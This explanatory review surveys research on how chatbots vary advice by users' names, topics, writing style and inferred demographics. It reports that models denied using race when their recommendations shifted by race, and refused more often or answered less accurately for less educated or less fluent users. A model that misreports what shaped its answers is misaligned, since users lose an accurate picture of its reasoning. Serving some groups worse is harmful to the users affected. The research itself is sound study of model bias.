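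### Chat histories and their topics

A chat history contains more than clues to a user's identity. Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations per group and didn't control their topics. If several of one group's conversations happened to be about money problems, the models might have given that group different salary advice for that reason alone.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, tested this idea with about 34,500 real conversations. They added questions about salaries, health, law, politics and government benefits to the end of each and recorded the advice from three open models. Many of the differences between demographic groups were statistically significant but small. Where salary suggestions differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Suggestions differed by as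 much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

That contrast arises partly because averages over thousands of conversations always vary less than the most extreme individual cases. A fairer test compares pairs of users. The table shows the average difference between the salaries Gemma 3 12B suggested to the two users in each pair.

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
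| **Same topic** | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| **Different topics** | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Two users from the same group who discussed the same topic got suggestions nearly $1,500 apart. A different topic adds between $170 and $200 to that difference, and a different group adds at most $25, so most of the variation comes from something else in the conversations.

Some of the topic effects are somewhat understandable. Llama 3.1 8B suggested higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about job searches or tight budgets. Others are harder to justify. For example, users who had discussed their pets were more likely to get advice to see a doctor for the same symptoms.

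The models also did poorly at identifying users' characteristics. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, tried to identify seven from the conversations, but did better than guessing the most common group for only two, gender and English proficiency. If a model can't tell which group a user belongs to, it is unlikely to be treating the user differently because of that group.

Topics can still put a group at a disadvantage. Younger users talk about job searches more often, and these conversations lead to lower salary suggestions, which helps explain why younger users get slightly lower figures. But the title of Neplenbroek and colleagues' paper suggests a stronger link than the results support. Topics predict the advice well but account for only a small part of the difference between groups. When the researchers added topics to their statistical models, the influence of users' demographic characteristics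 typically fell by only about 15%.

### Language more common among women

Writing style is another cue that most users give without meaning to. For *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. One style used features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as "maybe", "don't you think?", "we" instead of "I", and adjectives like "lovely". The other was more direct and used fewer of these features. Van Koevering and Field then compared the documents that four models wrote in response to the two versions.

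The requests in the woman-associated style generally led to simpler documents, with shorter words and sentences. GPT-4's emails and job applications were also less formal. According to the abstract, the documents were also shorter, but the difference in word count was significant only for GPT-4's emails. GPT-4's documents did not differ significantly in politeness or confidence.

Copying the style of the request doesn't seem to fully explain the models' responses. Van Koevering and Field tested how well the complexity of a request predicted the complexity of GPT-4's document, and found that it explained at most 34% of the variation, and usually far less.

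They then added an instruction to sign the document with a common man's or woman's name. The name had almost no effect on any of their measures, while the user's writing style had about as large an effect as before.

The main weakness is that the woman-associated requests sounded less natural than real ones. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated their realism 3.35 on average, compared with 4.33 for the direct versions and 4.37 for real requests. One real request asked the chatbot to improve a cover letter for a sailing instructor. The woman-associated version suggested working on it together, contained three questions such as "don't you agree?", and was several times as long. Few women write to a chatbot like this. The experiment shows that style can have an effect, but it probably exaggerates the effect for a typical woman. It also didn't compare real requests from men and women.

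Van Koevering and Field also examined a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal numbers. The probes identified the style of the request with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%, where guessing would give about 50%. The researchers conclude that the model registers the gender of a name but doesn't use it when writing. This is possible, but the paper's results are from GPT-4 unless otherwise stated, so the finding that names had no effect on the documents seems to come from GPT-4 rather than Llama.

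### What a null result for names means

A null result for names is still useful because changing only the name shows clearly whether the same person with the same request would get different advice under another name. This is the question that matters for a user whose stored first name is the only thing a chatbot knows about her. Chat histories are more realistic, but when they produce a gap, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the user's group, the topic, the length of the conversation or something else.

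The null result for names in the advice study by Tonneau and colleagues is also stronger than most. In the Bocconi study of hiring, an average gap near zero hid larger gaps that cancelled out across occupations. The average in the advice study could hide much less, because the shifts for Black and white names had a correlation of 0.99. The least variable set of shifts on the yes-or-no questions had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. With that much variation, the gap between Black and white names on a single question would have a standard deviation of about 2 points. Larger gaps are possible on a few questions, but not on most.

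However, as with any name-swap test, the result covers only the effect of the name. Black users may still get different advice, for example because some write in AAVE. The result also doesn't show that a model would ignore race if it knew it, since GPT-5.2 often doesn't infer a user's race from a name. Researchers should at least check whether the model connects the names with the group before they read a null result as evidence of equal treatment. Tonneau and colleagues and Weeber and colleagues recommend testing several cues. The results are most useful if researchers report them separately for each cue, because an average over names, dialects and chat histories wouldn't describe any actual user.

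Restricting the form of the answers also limits what these tests can find. Tonneau and colleagues allowed only "yes", "no" or a number, and Weeber and colleagues did the same for most of their tasks. Two users who ask whether to see a doctor might both get a "yes", even if in an ordinary chat one would have learned which symptoms are urgent and the other would only have been reassured. OpenAI found the most harmful stereotypes in stories, which involve far more choices than a one-word answer.

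Longer answers help reveal differential treatment only if researchers measure the features that differ. Weeber and colleagues included one free-writing task, but their judge model rated only the text's position on a political issue. Van Koevering and Field tested names on whole documents, but mostly measured features such as word length and formality. If a chatbot suggested engineering projects to Anthony and classroom projects to Ashley in words of similar length and formality, those measures would not detect the difference.

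## Associations learned from text

In OpenAI's "ece" example, ChatGPT suggested education projects to Ashley about half the time and to Anthony about 5% of the time, so it must have learned something about their names. The simplest explanation is that the two names appear near different words in training text, and that this is enough to change the answer. Another explanation is that ChatGPT tailors its answers to users, but that would also require a learned link between the name Ashley and what she probably wants. The dispute is over whether the link is enough by itself or whether training a chatbot to suit its users also affects the answer.

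### From a name to an answer

Some names appear more often in training text near certain jobs, places and traits, partly because women and men hold different jobs and partly because writers stereotype them. A language model learns by predicting this text, and a name is a useful clue to what comes next. Training adjusts the numbers the model uses to represent a name so that they reflect the words the name usually appears with. When the name appears in a chat, those numbers affect how the model predicts its answer.

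Probability theory gives a rough idea of how far a name should move a prediction. If the name and the wording of the request are separate clues to the subject, then

**odds of education, given the name = odds of education without the name × P(name | education) / P(name | engineering)**

The fraction is the name's frequency in texts about education divided by its frequency in texts about engineering. Training pushes a model's predictions towards the result of this formula, although the model doesn't work through the formula itself.

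ChatGPT's answers imply odds of early childhood education over electrical engineering of about 1 to 1 for Ashley and 1 to 19 for Anthony, so changing the name from Anthony to Ashley multiplied the odds by 19. Simple copying of the training text could produce a gap this large. Suppose women are 90% of the people in texts about early childhood education and 20% of those in texts about electrical engineering. The odds that a person is a woman are then 9 to 1 in the first and 1 to 4 in the second, a ratio of 36. With these invented figures, a model that copied its training text exactly would separate the names more sharply than ChatGPT did.

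The formula may also explain why names matter less in detailed requests. If Ashley mentions resistors, and this multiplies the odds of engineering over education by 1,000, she gets engineering projects 99.9% of the time. Anthony gets them slightly more often, but the difference is too small to notice. Adding biographies shrank the pay gaps in Nghiem and colleagues' study, and stating a value removed most of the gaps in bicycle offers. Both results are what one would expect if names mainly fill in missing information.

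On this account, a model can treat users differently without aiming to. It also doesn't need to classify a user by race or gender first, because it can link a name directly to a job or a price.

### Names before chatbots

*Word embeddings* are an older technology that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several studies found that word embeddings trained on ordinary text show associations resembling people's results on the Implicit Association Test. In that test, people sort words with two keys, and researchers measure how quickly they respond when a group and a trait share a key. Word embeddings don't interact with users and have no post-training, so these associations must come from the text.

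*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) looked for associations with names without choosing the stereotypes in advance. The researchers gave an algorithm a list of names from Social Security records, and it searched three public embeddings for statistically significant associations, using a method that limits false discoveries. Crowd workers confirmed that most of these associations matched human stereotypes. An automatic search is useful because experts test only for the biases they think of. An American researcher, for instance, might never check whether Indian surnames carry associations with caste.

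*Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (Dev, 2019) describes names as "masked carriers" of gender bias and extends its method to race, ethnicity and age. This is good evidence that ordinary text links names to stereotypes, but weaker evidence about chatbots. A word embedding stores one fixed list of numbers for "Ashley", whereas a chat model recalculates its representation of the name based on the whole prompt.

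### What current models store about a name

Before a language model processes a name, software splits it into *tokens*, which are common words or fragments of words. A common name such as Emily may be a single token, while Lakeshia may become several. Those fragments also occur in other names, so a name that rarely appears in the training text can still pick up associations from names that share its fragments.

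A difference in how a chatbot treats two lists of names could partly reflect how the software splits the names into tokens. It could also reflect how common the names are, which affected selection in Wilson and Caliskan's résumé test. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites an earlier paper, *Nichelle and Nancy*, on how demographic attributes and token length both influence first-name bias. Researchers could separate these influences by choosing names that match in frequency and number of tokens but differ in the race or gender they suggest.

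Van Koevering and Field probed a model's internal numbers, which shows that the model stores demographic information but not necessarily that it uses it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found evidence that models do use such information. Altering internal patterns that track race and gender changed the models' hiring decisions. Cues as subtle as the college on a résumé could produce a bias that the models' written reasoning did not reveal.

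More recent evidence from models' answers extends well beyond hiring. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models in two experiments with over 4 million judgments. In one experiment, models labeled or rated texts across 39 tasks, and names in the texts shifted the ratings in line with racial stereotypes. Tailoring probably doesn't explain this, because the names belong to people in the texts and a researcher who asks for labels presumably wants accurate ones.

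Comparing languages is another way to test the account, since text in different languages contains different stereotypes. StereoTales (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, May 2026) analyzed more than 650,000 stories by 23 models in 10 languages. Harmful stereotypes were usually specific to one language or shared within a cultural region, and changing the language of the prompt changed which groups they affected. This fits learning from text very well, but it doesn't rule out tailoring, because a prompt in Spanish also gives the model information about the user.

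*Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) describes an experiment that gives more direct evidence of cause by changing the training text. It reports that models trained further on partisan American tweets took on the biases in those tweets. These biases concerned political groups rather than names, but the experiment shows that changing the text alone can change how a model describes people.

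### Associations in models that pass bias tests

Most companies train their chatbots not to express stereotypes openly, and GPT-4 had already done well on several tests of this. On one set of ambiguous questions, for instance, it correctly replied 98% of the time that it didn't have enough information. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which later appeared in PNAS, adapted the Implicit Association Test to chat models to look for subtler associations.

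A model can't press keys, so the researchers measured its choices instead of its speed. A prompt might give the names Julia and Ben and a shuffled list of words such as "wedding" and "office", then ask the model to write one of the names after each word. The score is

**bias = share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype + share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype − 1**

A score of 1 means that every word fits the stereotype, 0 means no association, and −1 means a complete reversal. In one example, GPT-4 assigned 14 school subjects to "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven subjects it gave to girls were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven it gave to boys were sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for a score of 1.

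One study tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, using about 33,600 prompts. It found an association for 19 of the 21. Larger models tended to show stronger associations.

Names produced weaker effects than words for the groups themselves. The models linked the word "black" most strongly with negative words, and African and Arab names less strongly. Of the 21, only Asian and Hispanic names had no overall association with negative words. Weeber and colleagues also found that names had weaker effects than stated identity.

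#### Whether the associations affect decisions

Bai and colleagues then tested whether the models also made stereotyped choices. In one task, the model wrote short profiles of two candidates and decided which should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 tended to pick candidates with white names for the executive job and those with Black, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for the secretarial one. Across all the models, decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than in the word test. When the researchers had GPT-4 review its own answers, it largely failed to detect the bias.

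The two tests sometimes give different results. Asian and Hispanic names had no overall link with negative words, but GPT-4 still assigned people with those names to the lower-status job. A general dislike in the training text can't easily explain this, but a link between particular names and particular jobs could.

To measure the connection between GPT-4's associations and its decisions, the researchers had it write out its associations and then make a decision in a single prompt. Going from no association to the strongest possible one multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, enough to raise an even chance to about 73%. The connection could be weaker in a fresh conversation, because GPT-4 may have just continued the pattern in the text it had written.

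The word test also encourages stereotyped answers. A person who rejects the idea that science is for boys could still guess which word the tester expects. Bai and colleagues say they don't necessarily want a model with no associations, since it might be unable to recognise a stereotype. The decision tasks only partly avoid this problem with the word test, because the researchers chose options that matched the stereotypes and had the model compare two people. When they asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, the bias shrank. For example, GPT-4 agreed in 91% of cases that female students should study science, and in 100% that they should study humanities.

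### Does post-training remove an association?

Post-training could weaken the association itself, or it could only teach the model not to express it in the situations that post-training covers. The model's behavior in those situations would look the same either way, but a suppressed association could reappear in unfamiliar ones.

Bai and colleagues' results suggest suppression, since the models passed the familiar tests and failed the new ones. But the study didn't test the same models before post-training, so it can't rule out that post-training weakened the associations without eliminating them.

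Other studies find less bias after post-training. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences such as "We are…". Nearly all the models without post-training favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did. In OpenAI's study, harmful gender stereotypes on selected tasks fell to about a fifth of their earlier level. Both studies measured what the models wrote, so neither shows how much of the learned association remained inside them.

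Removing these associations completely would be a strange goal. A model has to associate the name with women to choose a likely pronoun for a character called Ashley, and it needs information about which jobs are mostly done by women to answer a question about the labour market. For someone asking for career advice, the concern is whether these associations affect the advice.

#### The startup pitch experiment

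In *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, Tristan Botelho of the Yale School of Management and his colleagues had GPT evaluate identical startup pitches under different founders' names, for a total of 26,000 evaluations. The study is sometimes presented as proof of hidden bias. For example, the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Ученые из Йельского университета поймали ИИ на скрытой дискриминации* ("Yale scientists catch AI in hidden discrimination"), says that neutral text hides internal assessments that demographic signals have already distorted.

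The study's abstract doesn't support this description. GPT did not systematically give lower scores to founders from underrepresented minorities. It avoided ranking them last but did not make them more likely to win. An earlier version of the abstract says that GPT "modestly supported" them.

If GPT ranks four equally good pitches, each should come first a quarter of the time and last a quarter of the time. Suppose a minority founder's pitch instead comes last only 15% of the time but still comes first 25% of the time. Its chance of a middle place then rises from 50% to 60%. This helps the founder if an investor rejects only the last-ranked pitch, but makes no difference if the investor funds only the top-ranked one.

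Botelho et al. call the pattern "symbolic compliance", meaning that the model avoids visible discrimination without changing how it judges the pitches. Their follow-up experiments give this some support. When GPT saw another evaluator's biased opinion, it corrected openly identity-based bias more readily than bias presented as neutral business criticism, though even those corrections were limited. This shows that GPT is poor at correcting disguised bias in someone else's opinion, but not that its own scores contain such bias. It is also not obvious that a name disadvantages a founder who wins as often as everyone else.

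### Associations that form during use

Models can also form associations that aren't in their training text. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago that produced a new one. The researchers told models to act as a hiring consultant in the fictional Toma City, whose residents came from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one person from each village applied for a job, with jobs ranging from lawyer to janitor. The model chose one applicant and was told whether the hire had worked out, earning a point if it had.

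In the main experiment, everyone had the same 90% chance of success in every job, so a person's village had no bearing on success. The models still sorted the villages into different kinds of work. They did so more strongly than human participants had, and newer and larger models were worse than older and smaller ones.

A model can produce this result simply by hiring from whichever village last succeeded in a type of job and switching only after a failure. There are four types of job, so each comes up about ten times. If a Tufa gets the first legal or managerial job and the first nine hires all succeed, Tufas will fill all ten. The chance of that is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The model then earns plenty of points without trying the other villages, which would have done just as well.

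When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10%, the sorting decreased, as this explanation predicts, because early failures force the model to try other groups. Telling the models to be fair had limited effect, but a bonus for hiring from villages that had rarely held that type of job reduced sorting in almost all the models to below the level expected from random choice, though Gemini remained biased. The sorting therefore seems to come from rewarding successful hires in a way that gives the model little reason to try anyone new.

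Relevant information about the candidates also reduced sorting. In a version about resettling refugees, giving their age and education lowered the researchers' index of sorting by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for giving their hair colour and tattoo shape.

The researchers also tried giving the groups slightly different abilities, with success rates from 75% to 90% depending on the job. After 40 rounds, the models named the best group for a type of job 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and extending the test to 80 rounds didn't help. Reliably telling a 90% success rate from a 75% one takes roughly 100 hires from each group, but 80 rounds allow only about five per group in each type of job. Nobody could have done well with so little data, though a careful evaluator would have admitted to not knowing.

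These new associations exist only in the record of the conversation, so a new chat starts without them unless memory carries them over. They can't explain the results of ordinary name-swap tests, which give the model one request and no feedback. They matter more for a hiring system that receives reports on earlier recruits. If the first few engineers it recommended had women's names and did well, it might start to prefer women's names for engineering without drawing on historical stereotypes.

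### Preferences that history doesn't predict

The hardest results to explain with the association account are those in which models favour groups that employers have historically treated worse. Rozado found a general preference for women, which copying the labour market would not produce. Karvonen and Marks report that whenever their realistic hiring prompts produced a bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, in every model and scenario they tested.

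*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gave language models and people the same survey experiments, which describe invented people and vary several of their characteristics at once. The models were less likely to hire men than women, and versions of Llama and Mistral were more likely to hire African Americans than white people. Human respondents showed neither preference, which suggests the models weren't copying what people say in surveys.

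A defender of the association account can reply that training text includes articles about discrimination, employers' diversity statements and advice to recruiters, as well as records of who got which job. A prompt that reads like a formal hiring decision may lead the model to continue in the style of those texts. This would help explain why adding a description of a company's culture could bring out preferences that simpler prompts did not. Bai and colleagues also found associations favourable to gay people in their tests, so a learned association can help a minority.

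This reply may be right, but it makes the account hard to disprove. If some training text can explain a preference for men and other text can explain a preference for women, the account fits any result. Testing it would require predicting the direction of the preference from the text before running the experiment.

Post-training is the other main suspected cause. *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that "over-corrects", producing general talk of diversity when asked about minorities. The same model still gave stereotyped suggestions for occupations, and only white, straight, cisgender, non-religious men got suggestions unrelated to their group. A model can therefore keep an old stereotype after acquiring a newer correction. In hiring, this could produce a general preference for women alongside a tendency to match each gender to its usual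 jobs, as in Nghiem and colleagues' results.

Some reversals may result from the test's wording. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2024) criticises tests that insert different group labels into the same sentence. American writers seldom mention that someone is white unless race is already the subject, so a prompt that describes "a white applicant" may resemble an unusual and more contentious kind of text. But this can't explain a preference that appears when only the names change.

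Overcorrection also doesn't easily explain the detailed results. The models Rozado tested favoured women for opportunities such as promotions but not in layoffs or evictions, while GPT ranked minority founders last less often without picking them as winners more often. Both patterns could come from post-training, since the groups, tasks and models all differed, but no single rule about helping disadvantaged groups predicts both.

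The best test would run the same realistic hiring prompts on a model before and after post-training, changing only the names. If the preference for women appeared before post-training, the pretraining text would be its likely source. For now, Wang, Shen and Thaler's finding that alignment increases the weight of gender and race suggests that the source is post-training.

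## Adapting answers to the presumed user

Post-training could also make names matter for a more benign reason than overcorrection. Companies train chatbots to give answers that people like, and people tend to like answers that suit them, so a chatbot may learn to infer who is asking and fit the answer to that person. On this account, ChatGPT gives Ashley education projects because it infers that she is a woman and therefore more likely to be asking about teaching small children than about studying circuits.

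Tailoring also relies on learned associations, but the two explanations predict different results. If association alone explains the effect, a name should shift the answer in much the same direction whether it belongs to the user or to someone the user mentions. If the chatbot tailors its answers, the user's own name should have a larger effect, and that effect should grow during post-training.

To tailor an answer, a chatbot has to infer the user's group, guess what people in that group want, and decide whether the request calls for a tailored answer at all. Each step can fail separately. A user named Ashley may be a man, or may be a woman who works as an electrical engineer and doesn't want what the chatbot guessed women want. Ashley's gender and profession are both irrelevant if the question is what 44 divided by 4 is.

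Most research on these steps uses cues other than names. The main exception is *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which gave models users' first names from 30 countries.

### How training could reward tailoring

During post-training, companies show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They train a *reward model* to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the usual formula for a prompt *x* and two answers *y₁* and *y₂*:

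**P(person prefers y₁) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))**

Here *r* is the reward model's score. The prompt may contain the user's name, so the same answer can score differently for different users.

Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men prefer a simple explanation of some topic to a technical one. If the prompts contain no sign of gender, the preferences split evenly and the reward model scores the two explanations equally. If the prompts contain names, it can learn to score the simple explanation ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher than the technical one under a woman's name and 0.2 points lower under a man's. A chatbot that always gave the higher-scoring answer would then give every woman the simple explanation and every man the technical one.

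Companies usually limit how far this training can move a chatbot from its starting point, so the real effect would be smaller. But training can in principle turn a slight difference in taste into a large difference in treatment.

Whether a chatbot adapts its answers to the presumed user depends on data that companies seldom publish. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes the usual way of training a reward model as pooling everyone's ratings on the assumption that people want the same things. Such a model has no record of who preferred what, but it could still learn patterns from names in the prompts.

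Elle compared survey responses from 60 American groups with the opinions that seven open reward models scored highly. The models differed in how closely they matched the public overall, but they largely matched the same groups best, notably people from the South with less formal education. Some also preferred stereotyped answers, though the stereotypes varied by model. Prompting the models to reflect a particular group's preferences didn't solve these problems. Reward models can therefore carry social biases into a chatbot's training, but this evidence is indirect because Elle did not test whether they favour different answers for different users.

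OpenAI's comparison of training stages is evidence against the simplest version of the tailoring account. If reinforcement learning taught ChatGPT to tailor its answers by gender, harmful gender stereotypes might have become more common, but they became much rarer. But the comparison counted only harmful stereotypes, so friendlier or simpler answers to women could still have become more common.

### Inferring who is asking

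A chatbot can respond to a user's group without mentioning it, so some researchers look for the inference in the model's internal numbers. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used linear probes to read the user's age, gender, education and social class from Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from 2023. They displayed the readings beside the chat and let people change them. To make the model treat someone as a university graduate, for example, they scaled up the probe's weights for that group and added them to the model's internal numbers before it wrote an answer.

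The chatbot's answers changed when the researchers changed the readings. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, for example, the flights it described depended on the class the researchers had set for the user. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone provides, but the test is still artificial, because the model's ordinary inferences may be weaker than the ones the researchers imposed.

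Language models wrote the conversations used to train these probes by playing users from different groups, and they conveyed each group mostly through stereotypes. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Prompts* that this makes it impossible to tell how much stereotypes contribute to the inference. They instead built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each, a user said hello, with or without stating a group, and then made six requests about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some users liked bread and watching movies, while others liked things that research associates with one group, such as miso soup or beer.

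They trained their probes only on the greetings, then applied them to the rest of the conversation. When users had stated no race but mentioned stereotypically Asian interests, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified them as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Yet when users asked directly about their own age, gender, race or class, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers, so asking a chatbot is a poor way to learn what it assumes about a user.

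The inference sometimes affected what users would see. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian interests, the user asked for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, and Llama wrote one with Korean street food and K-pop. However, that request made it hard for the model to avoid guessing the user's culture.

Stating a group at the start reduced stereotyping but didn't always prevent it. If a man introduced himself as a man and then discussed clothing design, Gemma could come to represent him as a woman. When the topics clashed with the user's stated gender, the share of Gemma's answers to requests for advice or stories that mentioned the stereotyped gender was 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points higher than after neutral topics. Steering the model towards the stated group could counter this. When the user had stated no group, steering it towards "no information" made its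 answers mention the stereotyped group even more often.

These users talk about one group's stereotypes six times in a row, which real people rarely do. In their later study of real conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained similar probes on Gemma and Llama. Even when the probes chose between only two equally common groups, their best scores were around 70 out of 100, where guessing would score about 50. A model may therefore represent a real user's group less clearly than a stereotyped user's.

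First names often indicate gender well but are a poor guide to nationality. Pawar and colleagues asked models to list the countries that a name might come from and then to choose one. For 92.5% of Canadian names, the models listed Canada but chose another country. The figure was 55% for British and Brazilian names and 20% for Italian ones. The models assigned many of the Canadian and British names to the United States.

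The researchers call this the flattening of identities, though the guess is often reasonable. Far more people called James live in the United States than in Canada, so a model that has to name one country should say the United States. But a guess that is right for most people with a name can be wrong every time for the same minority, in this case Canadians called James.

### Guessing what the group wants

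Correctly inferring a user's background does not establish what that user wants. In their main experiment, Pawar and colleagues gave models a user's name, drawn from 900 popular names in Facebook data, and asked for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions. A judge model checked whether the top suggestion presumed that the user came from the name's country, and its labels matched human labels for 91% of 300 test answers. The researchers then subtracted the rate at which the same models favoured that country when given no name.

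Adding a name raised the share of presumptuous answers from 0.1% to 5% for clothing and from 6.1% to 9.8% for traditions. Most answers were therefore not presumptuous, but the effect varied widely between countries. Names from Japan, Korea, India and the United States had the strongest effects, with increases of 20 to 35 percentage points. With names from Canada, Sweden and Switzerland, some models suggested things from the user's own country less often than with no name.

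Word association could explain much of this, if names like Takashi often appeared near words like sushi in the models' training data. But the answers often opened with a greeting from the presumed culture or explicitly mentioned that culture. That looks more like tailoring, since the model was addressing the user as a member of a group.

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, studied advice with higher stakes. They sent about 120,000 invented requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations to seven chatbots, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Some requests stated the user's race, some mentioned an organisation or interest associated with a racial group, and some were written in an associated dialect, but none used names. For each answer, the researchers calculated the average share of residents or students of the user's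 race across the recommended places.

Stating a race changed the recommendations substantially for every group except white users, for whom they barely changed. Interests associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little. In their explanations, chatbots steered Asian users towards universities strong in science and engineering and told Black users about agricultural programmes. The mention of agriculture may not be purely a stereotype, because several historically Black universities began as agricultural colleges and still have "agricultural" in their names.

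The title's question can't be answered from these data, because the users were invented and had no preferences for the recommendations to match. A real Black student might be delighted or irritated by a list of historically Black universities. The study shows how much race changed the recommendations, but only real people could say whether the changes were useful.

The diversity of the answers gives a partial check. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the Black population of New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, compared with over 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A list of recommendations should not leave out the places where nearly all Black residents of these cities live, whatever their preferences. Llama's answers seem to treat a varied group as one type of person.

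*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) describes the same problem in models that received demographic profiles. In five of seven models, a profile made answers fit users better on average, by up to 0.27 on the study's accuracy scale, but only by moving each person's answers towards a group prototype. An average can easily improve this way. If 70% of a group prefer one of two kinds of answer, giving that kind to everyone suits 70% of them, compared with 50% if the kind is chosen at random, but the other 30% never get the kind they prefer.

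*PAFO* (2026) reports that reward models designed to personalise answers predict preferences less accurately for users whose tastes are rare in the training data. A model trained on data from few women who like highly technical explanations would serve such a woman badly, even if it had no bias about women in general.

### Deciding whether to tailor

How a user reveals her group can show whether she wants it taken into account. "Keep in mind, I am Black" is close to a request for tailoring, while mentioning a charity where she volunteers is not. The chatbots' answers in Kantharuban and colleagues' study partly reflected this difference, since stated race had a much larger effect than indirect cues. But the answers also changed in response to indirect cues that were irrelevant to the question, which a considerate adviser would have ignored.

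After each set of recommendations, the researchers asked whether the user's race had influenced it, and the models did not reliably answer that it had. The table shows the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users, for one model from each company.

| Model | Model said race mattered | Model said it didn't | Request had no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 37.8% | 15.1% | 13.1% |
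| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 17.1% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.5% | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.8% | 17.8% | 11.3% |

Race moved the average by two to seven points in cases where the chatbot said it had played no part. If those denials were accurate, the last two columns would match. Kantharuban and colleagues report a significant effect for non-white users in every model when it denied using race, though not in every comparison. For instance, the universities GPT-4o mini recommended to Black users averaged 11.18% Black students when it denied using race and 11.17% when it had no cue.

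A language model answers a question about its reasons by writing more text, and it has no dependable record of what influenced its earlier text, so the chatbots probably weren't concealing anything on purpose. The user still gets a false answer to a sensible question.

More recent models seem better at ignoring plainly irrelevant information. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a user profile, items retrieved from the user's history, or both. On a test of whether the model brings in irrelevant personal details, GPT-5.4-mini scored between 96.5 and 100 out of 100 in every condition. But when the details could be relevant to a request, it left out many useful options. Of the options the researchers considered useful, it mentioned 86.5% without personal information, 46.9% with a profile, and 39.1% with both sources.

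Retrieved items alone made almost no difference to this measure, at 85.1%, so the standing profile caused most of the harm. A profile is present for every request, which may lead a model to use it too freely. A name stored in ChatGPT's memory is present in a similar way, but it contains much less information about a person than a profile does, and the test did not measure the effect of names separately.

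### Worse answers for less educated users

Some differences are hard to describe as what the user wants. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2026, first posted in 2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested three leading models on two sets of questions about facts and common misconceptions. The user's traits came from short biographies placed before the questions, not from names, as Weeber and colleagues note. The models gave less accurate and less truthful answers, and refused more often, when the user had less education, spoke less fluent English or came from outside the United States.

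A user who left school early may want a simpler explanation, but not a false one. Tailoring could still be involved if a model simplifies an answer until it is wrong, or refuses because it assumes the user couldn't handle the information. Association could also explain the mistakes. If text by less fluent writers tends to appear near less accurate text online, a model that continues the pattern will make more mistakes after reading a biography like this user's.

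OpenAI found no such gap in accuracy between users' names. The biographies stated education and origin openly, so a name that only suggests these traits may not have the same effect. Elle found that reward models most closely matched the opinions of less educated Southerners. Given the biography results, matching a group's opinions evidently does not guarantee good service to its members.

### The case for and against using a name

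In its summary of the ChatGPT study, OpenAI says it expects and wants the chatbot to fit its answers to users' preferences, provided this doesn't introduce harmful bias. Users often want this too. A user called María who asks for dinner ideas, for example, may be pleased to see a Mexican dish. Weeber and colleagues cite earlier work in which tailoring answers to traits such as gender or race made the answers more helpful.

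A stronger argument for tailoring is that a chatbot that ignores everyone's background will still suit some backgrounds better than others. In Kantharuban and colleagues' study, white users got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, while other users had to reveal theirs to get places with more people like them. This is partly because white students are the largest group at most American universities, and any general list will reflect that.

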